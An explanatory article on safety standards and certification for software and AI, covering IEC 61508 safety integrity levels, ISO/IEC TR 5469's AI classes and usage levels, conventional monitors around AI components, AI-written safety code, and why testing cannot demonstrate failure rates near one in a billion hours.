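# Safety Standards and Certification for Software and AI: What They Assume Is Known About the System

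## What a safety standard certifies and what it assumes is known

A safety standard is a published document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets requirements or guidance for a product, process or organisation to protect people from harm. Safety standards have long covered boilers, wiring and machine tools. They now also cover the software in factories, aircraft, cars and medical devices, and committees are extending them to artificial intelligence. A certificate is a statement by an authorised body that a named product, process or organisation met stated requirements. Buyers and passengers rely on certificates because they cannot inspect the system themselves.

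A safety certificate can be no more reliable than the signer's knowledge of the system. An assessor has to know what the system should do, how its parts produce its behaviour, and whether the tests resemble real use. Engineers usually know these things about a brake or a relay. It is much less clear how much of this anyone knows about a large program, or about an AI system whose behaviour nobody wrote down.

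### Who writes standards, and who checks

The best-known international standards come from two bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts to technical committees. One joint committee wrote ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a report on AI in safety functions known to engineers as TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards then reissued it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe. RTCA, a US non-profit whose committees bring together manufacturers, airlines and officials, does much of the writing in aviation.

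A standard's "normative" clauses are mandatory only for someone who claims to follow it, and its "informative" clauses are guidance. All of TR 5469 is informative. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Peter Ladkin (2024) adds that courts pay little attention to this distinction and read both kinds of clause as the profession's view of how things should be done.

Outside parties can give a standard more force. A customer can write it into a contract, and an insurer can make compliance a condition of cover. Legislators can adopt the text as law or, as in the European Union, presume that a product built to certain standards meets the law. OSHA's *Mechanical Power Presses Update* (2021) records that in 1971 OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, turned a voluntary industry standard for metal-stamping presses into federal law. The industry has since revised its own standard several times,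 and in 2021 the agency was still asking the public whether the law should be updated to match.

Conformity assessment checks whether a product, process or organisation meets the requirements. Under self-declaration, the maker does the checking and signs the result. Other schemes require an outside assessor with no stake in the sale, and the assessor's competence must then be checked through accreditation. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, examines whether a laboratory or certification firm is competent, but does not examine the products.

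Outside checking can fail because nobody is willing to do it, as happened with stamping presses. A power press drives a ram down into a die to cut or shape metal. Many presses have a light curtain, a row of beams in front of the die, and if a hand breaks a beam during the downstroke, the control system stops the ram. In 1988 OSHA also allowed the curtain to start the stroke once the operator's hands were clear, on condition that an approved third party validated each installation at the start and at least once a year after that. No organisation ever applied for approval, so the condition could not be met, although OSHA (2002) noted that self-starting presses were in wide use in Europe. An industry association, quoted by the trade magazine The Fabricator, complained that the rule "holds the validator to an unattainable standard". One Ohio company, Interlake Stamping, had run such presses under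 a special permission since 1976 and counted no injuries with them in 26 years. It gave up its request for a permanent exemption because of the cost of the conditions, and removed the system in 2013. One firm's record is weak evidence that self-starting presses are safe.

### What the certificate covers and what stands behind it

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the closing die of a mechanical power press. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. US employers reported 204 incidents on mechanical power presses from 2007 through 2015, with 388 injuries, 39 per cent of them finger amputations, and OSHA believes that the count is too low. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe press still carries some risk. A requirement is a property that the world should have once the machine is running. For the press, the requirement is that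 no hand is in the die when it closes.

An assessor can certify a product, such as a particular model of light curtain with a particular controller, or the development process, meaning how the maker specified, designed, reviewed and tested the guard. An assessor can also certify the organisation, which means confirming that the company assigns responsibility for quality, keeps records and follows up complaints. This doesn't directly cover the product or its development process, and a company can do all this and still ship a guard that stops the ram too late.

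Different kinds of evidence also support different conclusions. Records of how the maker built the guard can establish that the unit on the shop floor is the one engineers designed and tested, and that somebody looked for mistakes along the way, but they don't establish how fast the ram stops.

Someone has to run the press to measure how it behaves. A test shows what the machine did under the test conditions. For brakes and rams, the results are also a good guide to behaviour between the measured points, because physical behaviour mostly changes smoothly. Software behaviour can change abruptly. Suppose a timer in the guard's controller overflows after seven weeks of continuous running, and the controller then ignores the light curtain. The press would still pass every test on the day of installation. Ignoring the curtain would be a systematic failure, which is one that comes from a mistake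 in specification, design or manufacture and recurs whenever the triggering conditions do.

An argument about the design can reach the strokes that nobody tried. Under the eCFR's *Mechanical power presses*, the current text of the federal rule, the curtain must stand farther from the die than a hand can travel while the ram is stopping. The rule takes hand speed as 63 inches (1.6 metres) per second, so a press that needs 0.2 seconds to stop needs its curtain more than 12.6 inches away. For self-starting presses the calculation is fuller:

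Ds = Hs × (Ts + Tp + Tr + 2Tm) + Dp

Here Ds is the minimum distance and Hs the hand speed. Ts is the longest stopping time of the press, Tp the response time of the curtain, Tr that of the control elements in between, and Tm the extra stopping time that the monitor allows as the brake wears. Dp allows for how far a hand can get through the beams before the curtain detects it. If the premises hold, the press will stop before a hand can reach the die, on every stroke. These are premises about the world: that nobody's hand moves faster than 63 inches per second, that nobody reaches around the curtain, and that the brake still stops the press within the time the monitor allows.

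Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, state the general principle that a guarantee proved about a model carries over to the real system only if the assumptions linking the two are true. They found 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions in 104 research papers on computer-controlled physical systems. Authors often underspecified their assumptions about sensing and perception and seldom stated those about neural networks.

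The same gap separates verification from validation. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, the description of what it should do at its own inputs and outputs. Validation is checking that the system, and its specification, meet the real need. An Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in September 1993 passed the first check and failed the second. The need was to lock out reverse thrust only while the aircraft was in the air. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US expert committee's report, the specification told the software to lock it out unless both main landing gears were under compression. The aircraft aquaplaned on the wet runway for nine seconds before reverse thrust came on, then ran off the end into an embankment. The software had done exactly what its specification laid down. Somebody had assumed that uncompressed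 landing gear always means flight. (Machine-learning engineers use "validation" for something else, a check during training on whether a model is still improving, and the two senses cause a good deal of confusion between the professions.)

### Written software and trained software

In ordinary software, designers write the logic. The press controller contains an instruction to release the clutch and engage the brake if a beam breaks while the ram is descending. An assessor can find that instruction, trace it to the requirement it serves, and test it.

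A neural network is made differently. It is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. As the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes it, a training program runs examples through the formula, scores the errors with a "loss function", and changes the numbers to reduce the score. The trained model is the formula with the final numbers. Engineers write the training program and choose the data, but nobody writes the rule the finished model uses to tell a hand from a strip of steel. A perfect score on the training examples does not guarantee a correct answer on a new picture.

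A camera and a trained model could replace the light curtain. Unlike the curtain, this guard could ignore the workpiece and react only to people, but it would be much harder to certify. Clause 9.2 of TR 5469, as adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, lists five problems in verifying and validating such systems: no specification in advance, behaviour that does not separate into parts, limited test coverage, unpredictability, and drift. Older safety standards assume that all five problems are absent.

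### Five assumptions

The *specification assumption* is that people can write down correct behaviour and the dangerous situations in advance. This holds for the light curtain. On self-starting presses, the curtain has to detect any object wider than an inch and a quarter. The drafters also foresaw that someone might walk through the beams and stand between them and the press, so they banned self-starting on presses with enough room to do so. The camera's developers choose training pictures and a loss function instead of writing a specification, so they may have fifty thousand labelled photographs of hands but no written definition of a hand.

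Engineers make the *separability assumption* when they trace a system's behaviour to parts they can examine one at a time. The distance formula depends on this assumption. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, the agency's plain-language guide, takes the curtain's response time from its manufacturer and adds it to the machine's stopping time. If the total is too long, an engineer can see which part is responsible. Suppose the camera misses gloved hands, so the team adds pictures of gloves and retrains the model. TR 5469 warns that data added to address one risk can disturb the measures against others. The model's performance on bare hands may have changed, and the team cannot find out by inspecting any one part of it.

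The *coverage assumption* is that the tests represent the conditions of real use. The federal rule requires the self-starting press's brake to be tested with the heaviest die, at the fastest speed and at several crankshaft positions, and those few measurements put reasonable bounds on what the press will do all year. Images have no comparable worst case, and the National Academies point out that camera data have so many dimensions that every image lies far from every other, which makes "coverage" hard even to define.

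A tester who samples real use very well may still be unable to predict what the system will do in a case outside the sample. The *predictability assumption* is that engineers know enough about the system to foresee how it will behave in conditions they haven't tested. The brake on a press must grip unless power holds it off, so anyone who understands the mechanism can foresee that the ram will stop in a power cut, even a kind of power cut that nobody has tested. A neural network's arithmetic is just as deterministic. Yet changing an image of a school bus too slightly for the eye to notice led AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, to label it an ostrich, and nobody could have predicted that by inspecting the network's parameters.

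The last is the *stability assumption*, that the system in use is the same, in every respect that matters, as the one that was assessed. Even the press needs monitoring to satisfy it, because brakes wear. A monitor times the stop on each stroke and blocks the next stroke if stopping has become too slow. On self-starting presses, nobody may adjust that monitor without the validator's approval. The camera's model does not wear, but its training pictures no longer match the scene if the factory buys gloves of another colour or changes its lamps. The usual remedy is retraining, which produces a different model from the one the assessor saw.

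Written software falls somewhere between the curtain and the camera. Its designers can usually specify it and often divide it into parts. But a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a nearly identical one, so coverage and predictability were problems long before neural networks. On stability, the National Research Council committee held that a modified system is a new system, because a local change can alter the behaviour of code that nobody touched.

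### Is good practice evidence of safety?

Because testing covers so little of what a program can do, many software standards rely on the development process. They require reviews, documents and testing methods, with more required where failure would be worse, and treat completing them all as grounds for confidence in the software. Software engineers have long disagreed about whether that confidence is justified.

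The National Research Council committee agreed that better processes can lead to better software, but thought the correlation too weak to count as evidence of dependability. It noted that an organisation with the very best process can still produce seriously flawed programs. Factories can infer the quality of a product from the quality of the process because a production line makes the same item thousands of times and inspectors can sample the output, but software teams rarely make the same thing twice. The committee most strongly criticised schemes that associate the most demanding set of prescribed practices with a failure rate below one in a billion hours, writing that such claims "have no scientific basis".

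Daniel Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, built on that study and went further, arguing that many certification standards do harm by imposing the same, often outdated, techniques on every part of a system and overloading assessors with paperwork. He cites a radiotherapy machine in Panama that had US regulatory certification and, in 2001, gave patients fatal overdoses because of poorly engineered software. This case shows that certification can miss a lethal fault, but not how often it does. Jackson also says that society has almost no data on the causes and effects of software failure. That weakens his own argument too, because without such data nobody can measure how much harm the prescribed practices prevented.

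Both called for direct evidence about the product. The developer makes explicit claims ("the patient never receives more than the prescribed dose"), states what must be true of the surroundings for them to hold, and supports the claims with tests and analysis in an argument that an outsider can check. Later standards adopted this idea as the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

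Defenders of process rules reply that direct evidence is often unobtainable, and some of the critics' own points support this. Jackson mentions a US air-traffic control system whose specification allowed three seconds of downtime a year; collecting the data to confirm that figure would have taken ten years. The committee accepted that its standard of evidence might cost too much for some systems, and concluded that people should then expect less of those systems or not build them. It also conceded that every argument about a product needs some process evidence, if only to show that the software in service is the software that was analysed. It quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who thought that testing improves software more than "it has any right to" because failed tests expose weaknesses in the methods and skills of the people who wrote the code. If Hoare is right, the way a team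 works affects what it produces, even though nobody can convert that effect into a failure rate.

The two camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. They disagree about whether an authority should refuse a useful system that lacks direct evidence or accept a well-documented effort as the best anyone can offer.

Trained models make that choice harder. TR 5469 describes two ways to check a trained model: engineers can analyse the finished model until they have an account of its behaviour that a person can follow, or they can judge it indirectly from how its makers chose the data and ran the training. According to the report, the first way is generally more difficult, and most of its advice on checking concerns the second. However, the long-established practices were developed for written code. Ladkin observes that the techniques in IEC 61508, the main standard for safety-related electronics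 in industry, do not handle a "black box" whose internal workings resist analysis.

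## IEC 61508 and AI in industrial safety functions

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software. It dates from the late 1990s, and the edition in force is from 2010. It covers nearly everything except avionics and medical equipment, according to *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011). Committees have derived narrower standards from it, including IEC 62061 for machinery and IEC 61511 for chemical plants and other process industries (*AI at work*, 2021).

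Before IEC 61508, safety engineers tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong. The standard instead has them quantify each risk and reduce it to a tolerable level. They can usually do this for hardware but not for software, so the standard uses a substitute for quantification that is a poor fit for trained AI models.

### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

Suppose a pump feeds liquid into a pressure vessel at a chemical plant, and an ordinary controller adjusts the feed valve. If the valve sticks open, the pressure rises until the vessel bursts. In a hazard analysis, engineers list such events and estimate how often each would happen and how much harm it would do. Where the risk is too high, they define a safety function, an action that brings the plant to a safe state or keeps it there. In this example, the safety function closes a separate shutdown valve if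 the pressure passes 10 bar. A transmitter measures the pressure, a logic solver (a small dedicated computer) compares the reading with the limit, and the shutdown valve cuts off the feed.

The safety integrity level, or SIL, specifies how reliable the function must be. It has two scales because an emergency shutdown that goes unused for years can fail unnoticed, while a function in constant use causes danger as soon as it fails.

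| SIL | Needed at most once a year: probability of failing when needed | Needed more often, or all the time: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The lowest failure figure on each scale is also the lowest that anyone may claim for a single system. The first edition (IEC, 1998) already had these limits, 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour.

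Part 5 of the standard, the IEC's guidance on choosing a SIL, offers several methods. One of them, layer of protection analysis, gives credit to each safeguard in turn. With invented figures for the vessel, it goes like this. The feed valve sticks open once in five years, or 0.2 times a year. A spring-loaded relief valve should then vent the vessel, but fails one time in a hundred. Somebody is standing close enough to be killed a quarter of the time. Without the shutdown, that makes 0.0005 deaths a year. If the company tolerates one death in a million years from this hazard, the shutdown may fail with a probability of at most

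10⁻⁶ ÷ (0.2 × 0.01 × 0.25) = 0.002

or once in 500 demands, which falls in the SIL 2 band.

The tolerable figure is a value judgement by the company or its regulator. The other figures are factual claims about the plant, and multiplying them assumes that the failures are independent. If the same sticky deposit can jam the feed valve and block the relief valve, the relief valve will fail far more often than one time in a hundred when the feed valve has jammed, and SIL 2 is too low.

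### A calculation for hardware, a list of techniques for software

Hardware wears out, corrodes and breaks at rates that maintenance records reveal. If a part suffers hidden dangerous failures at a rate of λ per hour and a technician tests it every T hours, a hidden failure lasts T/2 hours on average. The chance that the part has failed when it is needed is therefore roughly λT/2. If the transmitter has a λ of 1 × 10⁻⁷, the logic solver 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the shutdown valve 3 × 10⁻⁷, then with a test every year (8,760 hours) the combined probability is about 0.0018, just inside the target of 0.002. Testing every two years raises it to 0.0036, which is still in the SIL 2 band but misses the target for this vessel.

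The sum does not include the logic solver's program, because software does not wear out and its failures are systematic. If the program turns any reading above 9.99 bar into zero, every copy will fail to detect every dangerous pressure, and replacing parts after a yearly test will not help. An engineer could still try to estimate how likely the program is to receive an input it mishandles, but for the higher SILs this takes more failure-free operation than most projects can collect.

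So the drafters set a maximum failure probability for random faults and prescribed methods against systematic ones, a division that *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) also describes. Each component needs both a reliability figure and a "systematic capability" that suits the SIL, as the consultancy Silmetric (2014) explains. A SIL 2 label on the shutdown therefore combines a calculation about the hardware with a judgement about how people wrote the program, but doesn't show buyers how much it depends on each.

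The judgement starts from tables in part 3, the software part. For each stage of development the tables list techniques, such as modular design, formal methods (mathematical specification and analysis) and tracing each requirement to the code, and grade them at each SIL from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". A team may depart from the grading if it explains why and the assessor agrees. An annex then relates the techniques to properties that the software should have. For the software's architecture, *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) lists these:

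- correctness with respect to the safety requirements;
- freedom from intrinsic design faults, such as a crash or a deadlock, that would be wrong in any program;
- simplicity and understandability;
- predictability of behaviour;
- a design that people can verify and test.

The same annex grades rigour from lowest, where a tester relies largely on judgement, to highest, where systematic reasoning shows that the property holds. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, includes these grades in the templates its assessors fill in.

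The inference therefore runs from technique to property and from property to SIL. Ladkin objected in 2011 that nobody had reliably demonstrated a causal connection between process methods and product quality, which depends on how well people do the work as well as on what they do. His example is formal methods, which the standard highly recommends for the most critical software. If a company has a summer intern use a theorem-proving program to prove that the design meets the requirements, it has used formal methods, but the intern may have misread the requirements, misused the prover or checked a design that differs from the one in the product. The term "formal methods" also covers hundreds of techniques, and Ladkin counts 26 tasks for which engineers could use them routinely.

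This is an expert's argument, not a measurement, and the grades of rigour partly answer it. The argument is consistent with the weak correlation that the National Research Council's committee found. Neither shows that the techniques are useless, but nobody can say that the SIL 3 list yields software ten times as dependable as the SIL 2 list, even though the hardware bands for the two levels differ by exactly that factor.

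Ladkin proposed requiring demonstrations about the product. The developer would write unambiguous requirements, check them for consistency and completeness, and show that the design fulfils them, that the source code fulfils the design, and that the code on the processor fulfils the source. Few of these steps can be checked for a trained network, so the reform, which would provide stronger evidence about ordinary software, is even harder to apply to a trained model than the tables it would replace.

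### What the 2010 edition advises about AI

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* reads the 2010 edition as saying that AI is not recommended at SIL 2 or above, because it may interfere with the properties listed above. The advice is in the fifth row of the software architecture table. The row's full name, as the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces it in TR 5469, is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". It therefore covers AI that corrects faults in a running system, rather than all AI, and does not cover a network that recognises a person near a machine. The row is under review for the next edition.

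Even without that row, a developer would still have to show that the network is correct, understandable, predictable and verifiable. An annex to TR 5469 reviews the techniques tables one by one and identifies which techniques carry over to AI. Many do, but often only for the ordinary code around the model. Coding standards suit the libraries that do the network's arithmetic but are "very difficult" to apply to the model itself. Formal verification is possible to some degree, though hardly for a whole AI system. Requirements are hard to trace because they are hard to write. If the safety goal is to detect every pedestrian, for example, somebody has to define all the forms a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair.

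An assessor who completed every applicable check in IEC 61508 would know a good deal about the code that runs an AI model but very little about the model's learned parameters.

### Classes and usage levels

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether anyone has a way to assure it.

- Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards.
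- Class II is technology for which existing standards do not fully suffice, but for which it is still possible to identify additional requirements, methods and techniques. These must cover development, design, verification and validation, and must be enough to achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III is technology that engineers cannot develop and review under existing standards, and for which it is also impossible to satisfy the identified properties with related methods and techniques.

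The boundary between classes II and III depends on the state of knowledge as much as on the technology. A network can move from III to II with its parameters unchanged if someone finds an adequate way to check it. It could even reach class I if people could explain its behaviour completely. One product can also contain components from several classes. TR 5469 puts the C++ libraries that a neural network runs on in class I, and describes deep learning models as more likely to fall in II or III.

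A second scale describes what the AI does. The examples below apply it to the pressure vessel.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make the function's decisions automatically | A network decides when to close the shutdown valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make those decisions | A network looks for signs that the transmitter is drifting |
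| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the shutdown logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool writes an alarm display, and an operator decides |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A network runs the ordinary feed controller |
| D | Outside the safety function, and segregated and controlled so that it has no effect | A network on an isolated computer schedules deliveries |

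At levels A1 to C, class I technology follows the existing standards and class II needs extra requirements. For class III, the committee knew of no suitable set of properties and methods when TR 5469 came out in January 2024. At level D, the class does not matter, and the AI may keep learning in service. Developers therefore have a strong reason to argue that their system is at level D.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, make that argument for a system that would help crews pump compressed hydrogen into ships. If hydrogen leaks, one model estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings, and another forecasts how the cloud will spread, with an estimate of the forecast's uncertainty. On test data from an open-ended channel (no open dataset existed for the relevant room on a ship), the average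 error in the leak rate was 0.052 grams per second. An emergency shutdown with conventional logic acts on its own when the gas reaches the concentration at which it can burn. The shutdown does not use the AI's output, although both can read the same sensors, so the paper classifies the AI as level D.

That is defensible, since a bad forecast cannot stop the shutdown system from acting. But the forecaster is meant to help operators intervene early enough to avoid a shutdown, which is costly and disruptive. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. By that example, the forecaster belongs in level C, where its class matters again.

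In a later paper, on TR 5469 itself, Ladkin concludes that the document does not adequately address neural networks that act as controllers. Its underlying picture of an AI system is a model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries it. But in adaptive control, which NASA tried on a modified F-15 fighter in the early 2000s, a neural network adjusts the aircraft's control commands itself. Ladkin argues that such a controller is "one of the main actors" in the safety of the whole system.

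### The third edition and its silence on class III

The committee behind IEC 61508 has adopted the three classes for its third edition. BSI, Britain's national standards body, put the draft of part 1 out for comment. The draft scope applies the standard to class I software algorithms, and to class II only together with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that is to follow TR 5469. Class III appears only in a note that the SIL concept can apply to hardware running algorithms of any class.

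Because class III is out of scope, a developer has no route to claim conformity with IEC 61508 for a class III algorithm, although using one is not forbidden. A customer whose contract requires conformity could not accept such an algorithm as the part that decides when to shut the vessel's feed valve, but could accept it at level D or as part of the plant that the safety function guards against. The note on hardware could cause confusion, because a supplier could truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer that runs a model to which no SIL applies.

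Much will also depend on who decides whether a model belongs in class II. The developer has an incentive to say that adequate methods exist, and the assessor has to judge whether they do. ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, should settle many of these disputes, but it isn't finished. The comment period on its third part, which contains worked examples, closed in April 2026, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft.

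According to IEC (2026), voting on part 1 of the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the text is still in development. The IEC lists the same date and status for part 2, on hardware. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives an expected publication date of early 2027. The IEC's summary of part 1 lists a clarification about AI and "software technology class" among the main changes, so the class scheme was still in the text at the final vote. The summary does not repeat the rule on class II, and the wording could differ from the draft BSI published. If the rule stands and the new edition appears before TS 22440, class II will also have to wait.

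### A conventional monitor around an AI component

Most engineers who want to use AI in a dangerous plant put a simpler system around it instead of trying to certify it. For example, a plant's owner might let a neural network run the feed controller because it saves energy, but keep the conventional shutdown at 10 bar. The network can then control the feed in any way that keeps the pressure below that limit.

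TR 5469 describes three such arrangements. A detector can switch to a conventional backup or cut the power, a supervisor can keep the AI's commands within fixed limits, or several models can vote. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation on the draft, reserves voting for cases where neither a safe backup nor safe limits are known.

The limit for the vessel follows from a calculation much like the safety distance for a stamping press:

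P(trip) = P(max) − r × t − e

Suppose the highest pressure that the vessel can safely hold, P(max), is 12 bar, and the fastest possible rise in pressure, r, is 0.3 bar per second. The transmitter, logic solver and valve together take t = 5 seconds to stop the flow, and the transmitter may read e = 0.5 bar too low. The trip point is then P(max) − rt − e = 12 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 10 bar. The value of r must hold for the worst command that the network could give, but the size of the pump determines that value, whatever the network has learned. Control engineers do the same for more complicated systems with "barrier functions", which define a region that the system will not leave, even under the worst permitted command.

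This is the great merit of a monitor. Nobody has to predict the network, provided that somebody knows the plant well enough.

That knowledge is available for a pressure vessel but missing in many places where people most want AI. Conventional equipment has to be able to measure the danger, such as pressure or hydrogen concentration. A camera that looks for hands in a stamping press has to recognise something that no simple instrument can measure. If a conventional monitor could check the camera's answer, the factory could use the monitor instead of the neural network. Flehmig and colleagues make the same point about AI that interprets images, since a conventional controller may be unable to handle such data reliably.

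The system must also have a safe state and enough time to reach it. Cutting off the feed makes the vessel safe only if its contents stop reacting, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. The limits must also allow the AI some freedom of action. TR 5469 warns that limits that are too simple can lead the AI's behaviour to mimic the limiter's. In that case, the AI adds little.

The monitor's own SIL depends on the AI too, through the demand rate. If the network finds that running close to the limit saves energy, and the pressure now gets out of control once a year instead of once in five, the calculation becomes

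10⁻⁶ ÷ (1 × 0.01 × 0.25) = 0.0004

and the vessel needs a SIL 3 shutdown, although nobody has touched the shutdown. For an ordinary controller, IEC 61508 lets engineers claim no better than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, about one in eleven years, and expects evidence for whatever they claim. The evidence for a network would have to come largely from operation, and retraining the network would put the old record in doubt. A monitor spares engineers from foreseeing what the network will do on any given day, but they still have to know how often it will do something dangerous.

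If no conventional monitor is adequate, a second AI model can monitor the first. TR 5469 allows this if the developer can justify treating the two as independent, which is difficult. Classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence. Adversarial examples, such as the altered picture of a school bus that fooled AlexNet, generally carry over from one network design to another. If two models each miss one person in a hundred, they will together miss one in ten thousand only if their errors are independent. Using separate teams, training data and sensors makes independence more likely but does not establish it.

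### AI agents as authors of safety software

AI can also write the conventional program that protects the plant, without running in the plant itself. An AI agent, a language model that can write, run and correct code on its own, might produce the vessel's shutdown logic as a few hundred lines of ordinary code, and an assessor could read every line. It is an open question how much assurance the standard's tables of techniques provide when an AI wrote the code.

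IEC 61508 already has rules for software development tools, which classify tools by the damage they can do. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes by itself to the running program. A T2 tool, such as a test program, can miss a fault but cannot insert one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, can introduce a fault directly into the product, so the developer needs evidence that it conforms to its specification or manual, or another way to catch its errors. The draft software part of the third edition, IEC (2025), adds a normative annex on confidence in such tools, which would require developers to plan for their use and classify each one in the context where they use it.

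An agent that writes shutdown logic is a T3 tool because of its output, like a compiler. But a compiler translates a language with a written definition, usually gives the same output for the same input, and changes only when somebody installs a new version. No specification defines the correct program for a request in English. The agent may write a different program for the same request tomorrow, and its vendor may have replaced the model by then.

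The European railway committee has addressed this in a draft amendment to EN 50716, the railway software standard. The text in iTeh's *Railway Applications* went out for comment in April 2026, with comments due in June and publication forecast for April 2027. It acknowledges that AI can appear in tools of all three classes. If a tool depends on a model or service that changes, developers should record the versions and consider how to reproduce the tool's results years later, for instance by keeping a local copy.

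The committee also clarified that EN 50716's table of architecture techniques, which has a row for AI and machine learning, covers functions that run on the train or at the trackside. The table is "not directly applicable" to support tools or to the production of source code. For machine learning within the functions it covers, the draft lists four problems that nobody can yet be confident of solving, including whether a model "has learned the correct function". The draft does not apply the same caution to a model that writes the function's code. The amendment introduces no new technical requirements, so a model that writes code comes under the existing rules for tools.

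TR 5469 leads to a different conclusion. Shutdown logic written by an AI agent is at usage level B1, and if the agent belongs to class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. The railway approach seems more reasonable for code that people can read, because an assessor can examine it directly, which nobody can do with a trained network. But this holds only to the extent that somebody does examine the code, because an assessor who relies on the development process instead is relying on evidence about human teams.

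Some of that evidence still applies when an agent writes the code. Limits on module size, automatic analysis of the source code, measured test coverage and machine-checked proofs all concern the text of the program, whoever wrote it. Other techniques depend on the author being a person. The benefit Hoare saw in failed tests comes from programmers learning from them, but an agent may fix the one fault and make the same kind of mistake in its next task. Paperwork also loses value as evidence. A full set of plans, reviews and traceability tables used to show that a team had spent months thinking about the system, but an agent can generate one in an afternoon.

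Independence is even harder to achieve. IEC 61508 calls for someone other than the developer to check critical work, and the third edition adds requirements on levels of independence and on people's competence. If one model writes the shutdown code and a second copy of it writes the tests, the records will list a separate developer and tester, but both may make the same mistakes. For example, a requirement might give a pressure of "10 bar" without specifying whether it is absolute or above atmospheric pressure, a difference of about one bar. Both copies may well make the same guess, and the tests will then pass even if the guess is wrong. Two engineers could also make the same guess, but one of them might know the plant and ask which pressure was meant.

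## What testing can show about a failure rate of one in a billion hours

IEC 61508 prescribes techniques for software partly because few projects can run a program long enough to measure a very low failure rate. Civil aviation has the most demanding well-known target. A catastrophic failure, one that would normally destroy the aircraft, must happen less than once per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).

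### Where the target comes from

Regulators worked out the figure from accident records. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or about one in ten million hours. For convenience, and without counting them, the regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred potentially catastrophic system failures. They divided the rate equally among these, which gave each a limit of one in a billion hours.

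A target of one failure in a billion hours is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that flies about 100 million hours over 30 years. A system that only just meets the target has about a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe in that time, and each aircraft has many such systems.

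The target was meant for parts that break, and the US guidance excluded software faults from it. Then designers built fly-by-wire airliners, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and a programming mistake could destroy an aircraft just as a broken actuator could. Littlewood and Strigini argued that if the target comes from an analysis of risk, it has to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes. The committee that wrote the airliner software standard, now DO-178C, did not trust any method of estimating a failure rate for software, so it set none and gave guidance on good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini summed up this position as saying that a very low failure probability is required but, since nobody can prove it, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted".

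### How long a failure-free test must last

Suppose a program moves an airliner's elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up and down, and fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). A tester who has seen no failures can rule out any rate so high that a clean run would have been very unlikely. For 99 per cent confidence, that means every rate that would give a clean run less than one time in a hundred. For any confidence C, the highest rate that remains possible is

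λ(max) = −ln(1 − C) ÷ t

At 99 per cent, −ln(0.01) is about 4.6, so a claim of 10⁻⁹ needs 4.6 billion failure-free hours. (At 95 per cent it needs 3 billion.)

| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed at 99% | On one machine | On 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 53 years | 46 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 5,300 years | 6 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 53 years |

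Testing is practical for a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the upper edge of the SIL 1 band, because a hundred machines would finish the test in a little over six months. For a rate of 10⁻⁹, even a fleet's whole service life is too short. If the elevator program never failed in the fleet's 100 million hours, its makers could claim only a rate below 4.6 × 10⁻⁸, and only once the aircraft were due to be retired.

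One failure during the test raises the required test time from 4.6 to 6.6 billion hours. If engineers then correct the fault, the hours already run were a test of the old version of the program.

Sharing the hours among many machines also has a drawback, because it can miss failures that appear only after a long run. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that running a million copies for an hour each gives no confidence that the software will run for two hours. Ten thousand copies of the stamping-press controller could complete the 460,000 hours in two days, but its timer overflows only after seven weeks, so none of them would reach the fault.

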